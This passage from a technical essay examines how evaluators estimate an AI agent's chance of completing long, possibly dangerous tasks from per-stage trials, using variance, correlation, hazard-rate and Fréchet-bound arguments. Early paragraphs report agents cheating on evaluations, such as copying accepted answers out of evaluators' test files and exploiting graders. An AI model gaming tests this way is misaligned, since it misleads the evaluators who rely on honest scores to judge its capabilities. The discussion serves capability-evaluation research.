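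METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so the tasks provide little information about horizons that long. But results for the same model and the same recorded runs differed by a factor of more than 20, depending only on how the evaluators scored the model's shortcuts.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) had already mentioned many cases of cheating by GPT-5 that automated monitoring detected. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes how a developer had a similar experience with GPT-5.6 Sol after reaching 94 percent on a benchmark of command-line tasks. METR also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of the task can influence how often a model cheats. An evaluator who measures b under one set of instructions therefore can't assume that it will stay the same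 under another.

For an inability argument, the evaluator should ask whether the shortcut would work outside the test. Suppose that in the wallet task, the agent succeeds by using a website in 1.5 percent of attempts and by copying an accepted address from the evaluator's test files in another 0.5 percent. Strict grading excludes both and gives 0.5 percent, while final-answer grading includes both and gives 2.5 percent. The relevant figure is 2 percent, which includes only the website solutions, because a user can receive money through a website's wallet but gains nothing from an address copied out of a test. If the developer is worried about hacking, however, getting into the test files may be evidence of that skill.

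In some tasks, the order is part of what the agent has to get right. *HeLM* (2026) tests robots on tasks in which the correct next action depends on what the robot has already done. Its main score is the share of subtasks completed, and it records separately whether the robot kept to the required order and stopped at the right time. When the researchers used a strict success rate instead, the methods they compared with their own scored near zero on most tasks. The strict rate is the right measure for these tasks, but not when the goal is a wallet, which is just as useful whatever order the agent worked in.

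Cheating can also make a product estimate too high. A task with three milestones has three tests that an agent might exploit, and an evaluator who doesn't notice will record every exploit as a stage success. If undetected exploits add five percentage points to each stage rate in the running example, the product becomes 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.011, more than twice the 0.005 that honest work along the expert's route would give. These exploits raise the estimate without making the agent more likely to complete the task in the real world.

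### Making room for other routes

An evaluator can define milestones by their results, regardless of how the agent achieves them. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, does this in a task about an expense claim. One check tests whether the personnel system shows the claim as approved, and others test whether the right follow-up task exists in a customer database. These checks are still demanding. In one run, the agent earned 80 percent of the checkpoint score but failed the task because it had left one date wrong.

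This helps with unforeseen methods and with work that the agent doesn't announce, but not when the agent never produces the effect, as when it uses a website and puts no wallet software on the computer. The evaluator then needs a milestone that every solution must reach. For the wallet task, "a private key exists" is closer to that than "the wallet software is on the computer". But milestones that general are hard to find, and as the evaluator drops the unsuitable ones, the stages get longer and their success rates fall. If only the final milestone is left, a stage trial is the same as a full run.

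The evaluator can also write down several chains of milestones and add up their success rates. Suppose that in 100 first-stage trials the agent installs the software 20 times and opens an account on a wallet website four times. If half the trials that start from such an account produce a working address, the second chain contributes 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and adding the first chain's 0.005 gives the correct 0.025. The calculation gets harder when chains share stages or agents switch between them. The sum can still be too low, because it leaves out any route the evaluator didn't think of.

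*OS-Themis* (2026), a system for judging whether agents have completed tasks on a screen, selects milestones from the steps of each recorded run instead of writing them in advance. Over 1,409 tasks, it selected about seven per task. Because the milestones come from the run itself, the method works even when the agent takes an unusual route. But an evaluator can't prepare a start state for a milestone known only after the run, and if no run succeeds, there is no successful route to take milestones from. The approach is therefore better suited to grading full runs than to estimating a success rate when there are too few full runs to measure it directly.

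*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* prescribes the strategy in the prompt, so the assumption that the system follows a single route holds by design. Fixing the strategy works well for testing whether a system can reliably carry out a known procedure. It would be a poor way to test whether an agent is unable to complete a task, because someone misusing the agent has no reason to forbid an easier route.

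Grading only the final outcome counts success by any route, known or unknown, but evaluators must again run the full task, and they learn less about why the agent fails. For example, in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents that perform security tasks, checkpoints showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash had usually not reached the state it was supposed to reuse later in the task, although it had appeared to be bad at the reuse itself. The study recommends looking at both final outcomes and checkpoints.

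An efficient way to combine stage trials with end-to-end trials is to let every first-stage trial continue until its budget for the whole task runs out, and to grade the final outcome as well as the first milestone. If 2 percent of runs finish by another route, 100 such trials have an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 in 1,000 runs do, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Missing that route would make the estimate about a hundred times too low if the product of the stage success rates were 1 in 100,000.

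## When some runs are better than others

A product estimate can be far too low even when the task has a single route and the evaluator gets the start states and budgets right, because the agent may do better in some runs than in others. It might happen to make a good plan or find an unusually fast server, and this advantage can help at every stage of the run. Stage trials don't carry the advantage from one stage to the next, because each trial starts with a fresh agent.

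Suppose an agent attempts a task with three stages. In one run out of ten, it makes a good plan and then passes each stage with probability 0.9. In the other nine, it makes a poor plan and passes each stage with probability 0.05. The table gives counts for 80,000 such runs, a total that makes every count a whole number.

| | Good plan | Poor plan | All runs | Share passing this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
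| Start | 8,000 | 72,000 | 80,000 | |
| After stage 1 | 7,200 | 3,600 | 10,800 | 0.135 |
| After stage 2 | 6,480 | 180 | 6,660 | 0.617 |
| After stage 3 | 5,832 | 9 | 5,841 | 0.877 |

Suppose a task has three stages, and 10% of runs have a 0.9 chance of passing each stage, while the other 90% have a 0.05 chance, independently at each stage. The end-to-end success rate is 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 0.073. An evaluator who runs fresh trials of each stage measures the average success rate, which is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135 at all three. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.0025, which is about 30 times too low.

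The conditional success rate rises from 0.135 to 0.877 because the runs with poor plans drop out, not because the agent gets better at the task in any run. Runs with good plans make up a tenth of all runs at the start, two-thirds of those left after the first stage and 97 percent of those left after the second.

A hundred full runs would reveal this error, since about seven of them would succeed. But suppose that only one run in 1,000 has a good plan and the task has four stages. Each stage's marginal success rate is then 0.0509, compared with 0.05 if no run had a good plan, and no realistic number of stage trials could detect that difference. The product is about 1 in 150,000, but the true rate is about 1 in 1,500, and 99 percent of the successes come from runs with a good plan. A hundred full runs would probably all fail, so the evaluator would have no warning that the estimate was too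 low.

### How the error depends on the spread of ability

Let p be the probability with which a particular run passes each stage, and suppose that p stays the same throughout the run but differs between runs. Writing E for the average over runs, the end-to-end success rate over k stages is E[pᵏ], while the product estimate is (E[p])ᵏ. For two stages, the difference is exactly the variance of p:

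E[p²] − (E[p])² = Var(p)

With more stages, the product is still never too high, because the average of a power is at least the power of the average. This holds even if some stages are harder than others, as long as whatever makes a run better at one stage never makes it worse at another.

We can calculate the error exactly if p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). For a given mean, a smaller a + b means that runs differ more. The end-to-end success rate over k stages is

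E[pᵏ] = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

With a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the mean success rate is 0.1. Over four stages the formula gives 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.357 × 0.4375 = 0.0039, while the product of the marginal rates is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. The four factors in the first product are the conditional success rates. A run that has passed a stage is more likely to be a good one, so each pass adds 1 to a, just as each success did when the DeepMind team updated its beliefs about a stage rate.

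The next table keeps the mean at 0.1 and changes only the spread.

| Distribution of p | Standard deviation of p | End-to-end rate over four stages | Ratio to the product estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 450) | 0.013 | 0.00011 | 1.1 |
| Beta(5, 45) | 0.042 | 0.00024 | 2.4 |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 0.122 | 0.0039 | 39 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.212 | 0.030 | 298 |

Fresh stage trials can't distinguish the four cases. Each trial uses a new run, so it succeeds with probability 0.1 however widely the runs differ. To learn about the spread, the evaluator has to watch the same run attempt two stages in a row. Suppose the agent passes the first stage in 10 of 100 trials, and the evaluator lets those ten runs continue. If p follows Beta(0.5, 4.5), there is a 47 percent chance that three or more of them will pass the second stage. If all runs are equally good, the chance is only 7 percent. Ten runs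 are too few to settle the question, but they provide some evidence about the spread, which more fresh trials would not.

Starting each stage from states the agent reached itself can correct the bias if those states preserve what made the run good, such as a plan written in the transcript. This doesn't help if the advantage wasn't saved, for example if the server was fast in the morning and the evaluator resumes the run in the afternoon.

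### When an advantage at one stage is a handicap at the next

The product is too high if the runs that do well at one stage tend to do badly at the next. Suppose the download link for the wallet software expires after a few minutes, while creating the wallet requires the agent to copy a long recovery phrase without a mistake. In half the runs the agent works fast, and it gets the software 90 percent of the time but copies the phrase correctly only 10 percent of the time. In the other half it works carefully, and the two probabilities are reversed. Both marginal rates are 50 percent, so the product is 25 percent. But only 9 percent of runs pass both stages, since the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 in each half. Most runs that reach the second stage are fast ones, so the conditional success rate there is only 18 percent.

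Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a single fair coin to show how far the product can fall below or rise above the true success rate. If an agent passes both steps of a two-step task when the coin lands heads and fails both when it lands tails, each step has a success rate of 1/2 and the product is 1/4, but the agent completes the task half the time. If it passes the first step only on heads and the second only on tails, the product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes the task.

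They also observe that the second case depends on what counts as passing a step. Suppose the agent passes a step only if it can still complete the task afterwards. On heads, the agent then no longer passes the first step, because it is bound to fail the second. The first rate is zero, and so is the product, which is correct. However, nobody can check such a milestone by looking at the computer, since it depends on what would happen later. This definition also doesn't help with the first case, where both rates are still 1/2 and the product is still too low.

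### From correlation to error

For two steps, the error depends on how strongly success at one goes with success at the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the marginal success rates and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, then

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example with fast and careful runs, ρ is −0.64, and the formula gives 0.25 − 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.09.

Longer tasks need a formula for each stage. Let pₖ be the marginal success rate at stage k, qₖ the conditional rate, and Rₖ₋₁ the probability that a run passes all the earlier stages. Let ρₖ be the correlation between passing stage k and having passed everything before it. Lin and colleagues derive

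qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

The covariance between passing stage k and having passed the earlier stages is Rₖ₋₁qₖ − Rₖ₋₁pₖ. By the definition of correlation, this covariance also equals ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √(Rₖ₋₁(1 − Rₖ₋₁)). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by Rₖ₋₁ gives the result.

The last square root in the formula grows as success at the earlier stages gets rarer, which matters a great deal for the tasks that evaluators split into stages. Suppose a stage has a marginal rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.01. If half of all runs pass the earlier stages, the conditional rate is 10.3 percent, and the evaluator can ignore the difference. If one run in 1,000 passes them, the conditional rate is 19.5 percent. A correlation this weak can therefore nearly double a stage's contribution to the product, yet an evaluator would need roughly 40,000 runs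 to distinguish it from zero.

The errors at the separate stages combine into the total error. For three stages,

true rate − product = R₁(q₂ − p₂)p₃ + R₂(q₃ − p₃)

In the example with good and poor plans, this is 0.135 × 0.482 × 0.135 + 0.083 × 0.742, or about 0.009 + 0.062. Most of the error comes from the third stage, where nearly all the remaining runs have a good plan but most of the fresh trials have a poor one.

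Lin and colleagues also give a simpler limit: the total error is at most the sum of the gaps between conditional and marginal rates. In this example the gaps add up to 1.22, which is useless as a limit because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. They find the same problem on longer tasks. With 20 steps, each passed 90 percent of the time, the limit exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13.

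### Measurements on household tasks and chained questions

Few researchers have measured how strongly an agent's steps depend on one another. Lin and colleagues did so on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores through text commands. The benchmark includes a planner that can compute how many actions are still needed from any state. They counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number, and allowed up to 50 steps per run.

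For Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small openly available model, the team analysed 512 runs of 134 different games. Multiplying the marginal success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49.0 percent chance of getting through them without a wrong step, but the measured rate was 62.2 percent. Over all 50 steps, the product was 13.9 percent and the measured rate was 27.4 percent, almost twice as high. These figures are for avoiding wrong steps, not for completing the task, which the model did in 51.4 percent of the runs.

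Part of the gap probably comes from differences between games rather than between runs. If some games are easy throughout and others are hard throughout, pooling them makes the steps correlated, even if all runs of any one game are alike. Over all games, the correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier mistake was 0.079. Among runs of the same game, which is what matters when evaluating a single task, it was 0.035 (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.067). For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.021, and the interval included zero.

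When the team counted a step as correct only if it made strict progress towards the goal, the correlations within a game rose to 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama, with both intervals well above zero. This evidence suggests a positive dependence between steps, which makes the product of the success rates too low, but the size of the dependence varies greatly with what counts as a correct step. The evidence also comes from only one simulated benchmark and two small models, and each step is a single command, while a stage of a realistic task may contain hundreds of commands.

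The team ran a second experiment on chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics problems or trivia. Qwen2.5-32B answered the four questions in one conversation or in four separate ones, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. The product was clearly too low only for mathematics in a shared conversation, where it was 37.2 percent and the model answered all four questions correctly in 42.0 percent of the chains. For mathematics in separate conversations, the product was 39.2 percent and the measured rate was 38.0 percent.

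This is weak evidence that sharing a conversation makes the outcomes depend on each other. The correlation between mistakes in the shared mathematics chains was 0.089, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.023 to 0.159), and the team did not correct for testing four conditions. With 150 chains, the 42.0 percent has a standard error of about four percentage points. But the experiment left out most of what could link the stages of a real task, because no question used the answer to an earlier one.

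The model also gave a confidence rating for each answer. In the shared mathematics chains, multiplying those ratings gave an average of 84 percent, twice the measured success rate. The product was too high because the model was overconfident about individual answers, though the dependence between answers slightly reduced the overestimate. Multiplying an agent's own confidence ratings can therefore give a figure that is much too high on a task where multiplying measured success rates gives one that is too low.

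### Why drug developers can multiply

Drug developers also multiply stage success rates, but they measure each rate only on drugs that have passed the earlier stages. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an analysis by the industry association BIO and two partners of 9,985 transitions between phases in 7,455 development programmes from 2006 to 2015. BIO and its partners multiplied the success rates of Phase I, Phase II, Phase III and regulatory review, and estimated that 9.6 percent of drugs entering Phase I would be approved. Phase II had the lowest success rate, at 30.7 percent.

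Some drugs are much more promising than others, but this alone doesn't bias the product of the phase success rates. A drug normally enters Phase II only after passing Phase I, so the Phase II rate is already conditional on passing Phase I. Suppose half of all new compounds act on a well-understood target and pass each of two phases 80 percent of the time, while the rest pass each phase 20 percent of the time. Half of all compounds pass the first phase. Four-fifths of those have the well-understood target, so 68 percent of them pass the second phase. The product is 34 percent, which is the true share of compounds that pass both. The product would be too low if the company measured the Phase II rate on randomly chosen compounds that hadn't gone through Phase I, as fresh stage trials do. Those compounds would pass 50 percent of the time, and the product would be 25 percent.

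The product can still be wrong if the rates describe different sets of drugs. BIO's data contain about 1.3 transitions per programme, so the Phase III results come largely from drugs whose Phase I trials are not in the data. Suppose that only a fifth of the compounds now entering Phase I have the well-understood target, and that 32 percent of all the new compounds pass that phase. If the Phase II rate of 68 percent comes from the older mix, the product is about 22 percent, but only 16 percent of the new compounds will pass both phases. An evaluator who tests the first stage with this month's agent and reuses last month's results for the second can make the same mistake.

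Following each programme from Phase I until it ends removes this error, because the same drugs then supply every rate. But this takes years, and the accuracy of either method depends on the records. If a database leaves out drugs that companies quietly abandoned after Phase I, for example, the Phase I rate will be too high under both methods. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warn that earlier estimates relied on fairly small, industry-curated samples with possible selection biases. They used 406,038 trial records covering more than 21,143 compounds from January 2000 to October 2015.

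### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

In the example with good and poor plans, 86.5 percent of the runs fail at the first stage, but only 12 percent of those that reach the third stage fail there. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that agents become more reliable as a task goes on. Researchers have been debating a similar pattern in METR's data on AI agents attempting many tasks, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it.

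Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, provided it has got that far. Success then halves at regular intervals, as with radioactive decay:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord used the same reasoning that underlies product estimates, treating a long task as many independent subtasks that the agent has to pass.

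If the hazard rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time is 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR had estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. People did not fit the model as well. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate predicts 6 percent at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

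In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to the same kind of data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and the shape κ determines whether the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ for the models were mostly around 0.6, while the figure for people was about 0.37. Ord was persuaded because every model's estimate was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

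The shape makes a large difference away from the 50 percent point. With κ = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35 percent of tasks twice as long as T, compared with 25 percent under a constant hazard rate. It succeeds on 6 percent of tasks ten times as long as T instead of 0.1 percent, but on only 84 percent of tasks a tenth as long as T instead of 93 percent. Ord was still unsure of the exact curve because METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 20 times greater length for 99 percent success.

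A curve of this kind can fall even if the hazard rate is constant within every task. Suppose each task has a constant hazard rate, but half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent succeeds on 55 percent of one-hour tasks, so a single constant rate would predict 9 percent at four hours and less than 1 percent at eight. The actual success rates are 25 and 12.5 percent, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord had already warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

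Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, can't rule out a hazard rate that rises within every task. In a simulation where each task had a constant hazard rate but the tasks differed in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, close to the values that had convinced Ord.

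### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once provides the missing information, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80 percent of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35 percent. If every task had that success rate, two runs of the same task would both succeed about 12 percent of the time. With this mix of tasks, they both succeed 19 percent of the time.

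Zhao uses such pairs to find out how the hazard rate changes within a task. If a task has a constant hazard rate, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on an otherwise similar task twice as long. This holds for each such task, so it also holds for the average across them, provided that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In the example with two half-lives, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 38 percent of the time, which is also the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks.

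If each task's success rate follows a Weibull curve with shape k, two independent runs both succeed as often as one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. That task is four times as long when k = 0.5 (a falling hazard rate) but only 1.4 times as long when k = 2 (a rising one). The evaluator can therefore estimate 1/k by comparing how often two runs both succeed with how often one run succeeds on longer tasks. An estimate above 1 means the hazard rate falls.

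Zhao applied this to METR's two public data releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. No model's 95 percent interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so there is no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the older release, the intervals for the five strongest models all lay below 1, which suggests a rising rate. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The results from the newer release are less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

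These results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Runs launched together may succeed or fail together because they share infrastructure, which would make the hazard rate appear to rise. The method also treats a one-hour task as the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder for an agent than their human working time suggests, k can exceed 1 without the agent becoming less reliable as it works. Zhao acknowledges both problems and proposes testing the same task at several lengths. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and Zhao checked the proofs and results. The relation between pairs of runs and longer tasks is easy to confirm by hand, but the data analysis needs independent replication.

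Variation between runs of the same task biases a product estimate. Differences between tasks usually don't matter, because an evaluator is usually estimating the success rate of one task. Variation between runs would also make the hazard rate fall within the task as the weaker runs drop out. Zhao did not find a falling rate, which is weak evidence against very large differences between runs. It is weak because mistakes that build up over a run would raise the hazard rate and could hide the effect of those differences.

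An evaluator cannot correct a product estimate just by knowing how the hazard rate changes. The rate could fall because the later stages are easier, which fresh trials of each stage measure correctly, or because only the better runs are left, which those trials miss. To distinguish the two, the evaluator has to compare fresh trials of a late stage with runs that reached it from the start of the task. If the agent almost never completes the task, there may be only a handful of such runs.

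## Bounds when the dependence between stages is unknown

Even if an evaluator can't measure how strongly success at one stage goes with success at the next, the stage rates still limit the end-to-end success rate. Suppose the expert's route is the only one, and the marginal success rates at its n stages are p₁ to pₙ. Then

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ end-to-end success rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reports that Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that they cannot be tightened without some information about the dependence.

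The upper bound holds because every run that completes the task has passed the hardest stage, so the task's success rate can't exceed that stage's. The lower bound comes from adding up the failures. The share of all runs that fail stage i is 1 − pᵢ, so the share that fail at least one stage is at most the sum of these shares, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). The remaining runs complete the task, so the success rate is at least 1 minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative.

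In the running example, the stage rates are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1. Their sum, 0.55, is less than 2, so the end-to-end success rate lies between 0 and 0.1. The product is 0.005, so the true rate could be up to 20 times as high. With three stages that the agent passes 95 percent of the time, the range is only 85 to 95 percent, and the product is 86 percent. When stage rates are low, the range is wide relative to the product and the product is near the bottom of it, so the estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

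An evaluator may have reason to think the dependence is positive, for instance because a good plan helps at every stage. Positive dependence here means that runs that passed all the earlier stages do at least as well at the next stage as runs in general. Each factor in the chain rule is then at least as large as that stage's marginal rate, and the range narrows to between 0.005 and 0.1.

Even if every pair of stages is independent, the product of all the success rates can be wrong. Suppose two fair coin tosses decide which of three stages an agent passes. It passes the first stage if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin lands heads, and the third if the coins differ. Each stage has a success rate of 1/2, and the agent passes any given pair of stages 1/4 of the time, so each pair is independent. But no run passes all three stages, although the product of their rates is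 1/8.

### One run that faces every stage

The bounds assume that the success rates of all stages come from the same runs, but stage trials use a separate set of runs for each stage. To apply the bounds, we have to imagine a single run that attempts every stage regardless of how the earlier stages went, with the evaluator replacing the computer with the expert's version at each milestone.

The bounds allow for any dependence between stages, but they can fail if the trials start from unrepresentative states. In an unaided run, the agent has to continue from its own work. Suppose the expert stores the wallet in a format that the agent handles badly, and only 2 percent of the third-stage trials succeed. The upper bound drops to 0.02. If 8 percent of unaided runs produce a wallet, and the agent generates an address from half of those wallets, the true rate is 0.04, twice the upper bound.

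The end-to-end success rate can also exceed the upper bound if the stages leave out a route to completing the task. For example, if 15 percent of runs finish through a wallet website that the stages don't include, the success rate is at least 0.15, even though the calculated upper bound is 0.1.

### What forty failures can rule out

So far the stage rates were known exactly. In practice the evaluator has a limited number of trials, and in the hardest cases all of them fail. The DeepMind team's "Implement paper" task, with ten failures at each of four stages, is such a case. The forty trials are separate runs, so if the stage rates are p₁ to p₄, the probability that all forty fail is

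(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰

This is true however the stages depend on one another within a run. The 97.5 percent upper limit is the highest end-to-end success rate among all combinations of stage rates that give the forty failures a probability of at least 0.025. This limit depends on how we derive the end-to-end rate from the stage rates.

If the stages are independent, we want the largest product. Writing uᵢ for −ln(1 − pᵢ) turns the condition into u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ ≤ ln(40)/10, and the logarithm of each stage rate into ln(1 − e^(−uᵢ)). That function is concave, so moving two unequal values of u towards each other, without changing their sum, raises the product. The product is therefore largest when all four rates are equal:

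(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.0881

and p⁴ ≈ 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,600. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same worst case when they reanalyse this record. The limit is about six times lower than the DeepMind team's 1 in 2,700, which is a degree of belief and not a limit of this kind.

If the dependence is arbitrary, the end-to-end success rate can be as high as the lowest stage rate, m. Since all four rates are at least m, the forty failures have a probability of at most (1 − m)⁴⁰, which must be at least 0.025. So m can be as high as 0.0881, and the upper limit on the end-to-end success rate is about 9 percent. This is more than 1,400 times the limit that the same forty failures give if the stages are independent.

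*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) addresses a closely related problem in testing nuclear safety software. Its examples are the protection systems of two British power stations, Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, where testers could get the hardware for only one component at a time. The testers needed a bound on the failure probability of the whole system from tests in which no component failed. For a system that fails only if all its components fail, we can apply the result to a long task by reading "component failure" as "stage success".

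If a whole system passes N tests without failure, the rule of three, generalised to other confidence levels, gives an upper limit of ln(1/α)/N on its failure probability, slightly above the exact value. For a 97.5 percent limit, α is 0.025. For component tests, Bishop and Povyakalo look for the dependence that makes the system most likely to fail while remaining compatible with the results. In the worst case, the components fail only together. Each component then has the same failure probability as the system, so a component test is as likely to reveal a failure as a test of the whole system. The limit is again ln(1/α)/N, where N is now the total number of component tests. For forty trials, it is 3.69/40, or 0.092.

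We therefore learn no more from forty stage trials than from forty full runs, however the evaluator divides the trials among the stages. A run that fails the first stage has already failed the task, so forty failures at the first stage are forty failed full runs that the evaluator stopped early. To learn more from the other thirty trials, we have to assume something about how success at one stage relates to success at another.

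Bishop and Povyakalo's formula also covers tasks with several routes to completion, provided the evaluator has listed them all. N is then the number of trials on the route with the fewest, because all the risk could lie on that route. In one of their examples, adapted to our terms, the agent can finish either by passing one difficult stage or by passing two others. With 1,000 failed trials at each of the three stages, the 95 percent limit is 0.003. Dividing the same 3,000 trials into 1,500 at the single stage and 750 at each of the other two lowers the limit to 0.002. For more complicated arrangements, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to find the best division of trials.

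### One hidden cause

An agent doesn't have to be contrived to reach the 9 percent limit. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a single hidden cause determines once per run whether every attempt in that run succeeds.

For instance, suppose an agent refuses to help with a dangerous task in 91.2 percent of runs. In the other 8.8 percent, it agrees and passes all four stages. Each stage trial is a fresh run, so the agent's success rate is 8.8 percent at every stage. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.006 percent, but the agent completes the full task in 8.8 percent of runs. If an evaluator ran ten trials at each stage, there would be a 2.5 percent chance that all forty failed, which is the same record as in "Implement paper".

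In this example, the average success rate at each stage is as low as the trials suggest, but an agent that has passed one stage is certain to pass the next. A limit on the average therefore does not justify multiplying the stages' success rates, so the transport assumption of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues has to hold after every possible history. Their certificates for many attempts also depend on this assumption.

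Letting a successful run continue could expose the hidden cause, but a clean sheet contains no successful run.

### Information that narrows the range

Knowing that the dependence is positive raises only the lower bound. The upper bound, which is what matters for an inability argument, stays at 0.1 in the running example. If the evaluator knew that success at earlier stages never makes success at the next stage more likely, the product would be the upper bound. However, the limited evidence about agents suggests that earlier success does make later success more likely.

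An evaluator may be fairly confident that the dependence does not make things worse, without being certain. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider a system with two software channels that fails only if both do. They start from an assessor's probability that the dependence is "not worse than independence" and derive conservative bounds from it. We can see the effect in a simpler calculation with known stage rates. Take four stages with rates of 0.0881 and an evaluator who is 99 percent sure that the end-to-end success rate is no higher than the product. The most the evaluator should then expect is

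0.99 × 0.00006 + 0.01 × 0.0881 ≈ 0.00094

This is about 16 times the product, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt, which more stage trials of the same kind would not reduce.

Trials that cover two stages can lower the upper bound. Suppose the evaluator of the wallet task lets successful first-stage trials continue, and 5 percent of all trials pass the first two stages. A second set of trials starts at the second stage, and 3 percent pass both the second and third stages. Every run that completes the task passes both pairs of stages, so the upper bound falls from 10 percent to 3 percent. These percentages also have sampling errors, and the method provides little information when nearly every trial fails immediately.

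Knowing that some stages are independent of others can also lower the upper limit. Suppose, as before, that a failed test record has ten trials at each of four stages. If the first two stages may depend on each other in any way, as may the last two, but the two pairs are independent of each other, the upper limit is 0.0881², or about 0.008. That is 11 times lower than with arbitrary dependence and about 130 times higher than with complete independence.

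A limit on the correlation between two stages works in a similar way, but evaluators can easily misread the scale. As Ferson and colleagues point out, the correlation between two events often can't reach 1 or −1. For stage rates of 0.2 and 0.1 it can only lie between −0.17 and 0.67, so a correlation of 0.5 is already close to the strongest possible. If the correlation between the first and third stages of the wallet task is at most 0.1, the formula for two stages gives

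0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × √(0.2 × 0.8) × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.012 = 0.032

At most 3.2 percent of runs can pass both stages, so at most 3.2 percent can complete the task. But correlations between pairs of stages can't narrow the range to the product of the stages' success rates. Even if every pair had a correlation of zero, the end-to-end success rate could be anything from 0 to 2 percent, while the product is 0.5 percent.

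The evaluator also needs a source for the limit. Lin and colleagues measured correlations between single commands, but these may not hold for whole stages.

### How nuclear risk analysts handle dependence

People who assess the risk of nuclear accidents have had to multiply probabilities for decades. An accident may require operators to make several mistakes in a row, and multiplying the separate error probabilities can give an implausibly small figure. In human reliability analysis, the field that estimates these probabilities, analysts judge how dependent the mistakes are, using rules to support their judgement.

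The best-known rules come from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula that converts N, the probability that an operator fails at an action in isolation, into the probability of failing at it after failing at the previous action. The table applies the formulas to our four stages, with success instead of failure, N = 0.0881 and the same level of dependence at every stage after the first.

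| Dependence | Formula | Rate at each later stage | End-to-end success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.088 | 0.00006 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.134 | 0.0002 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.218 | 0.0009 |
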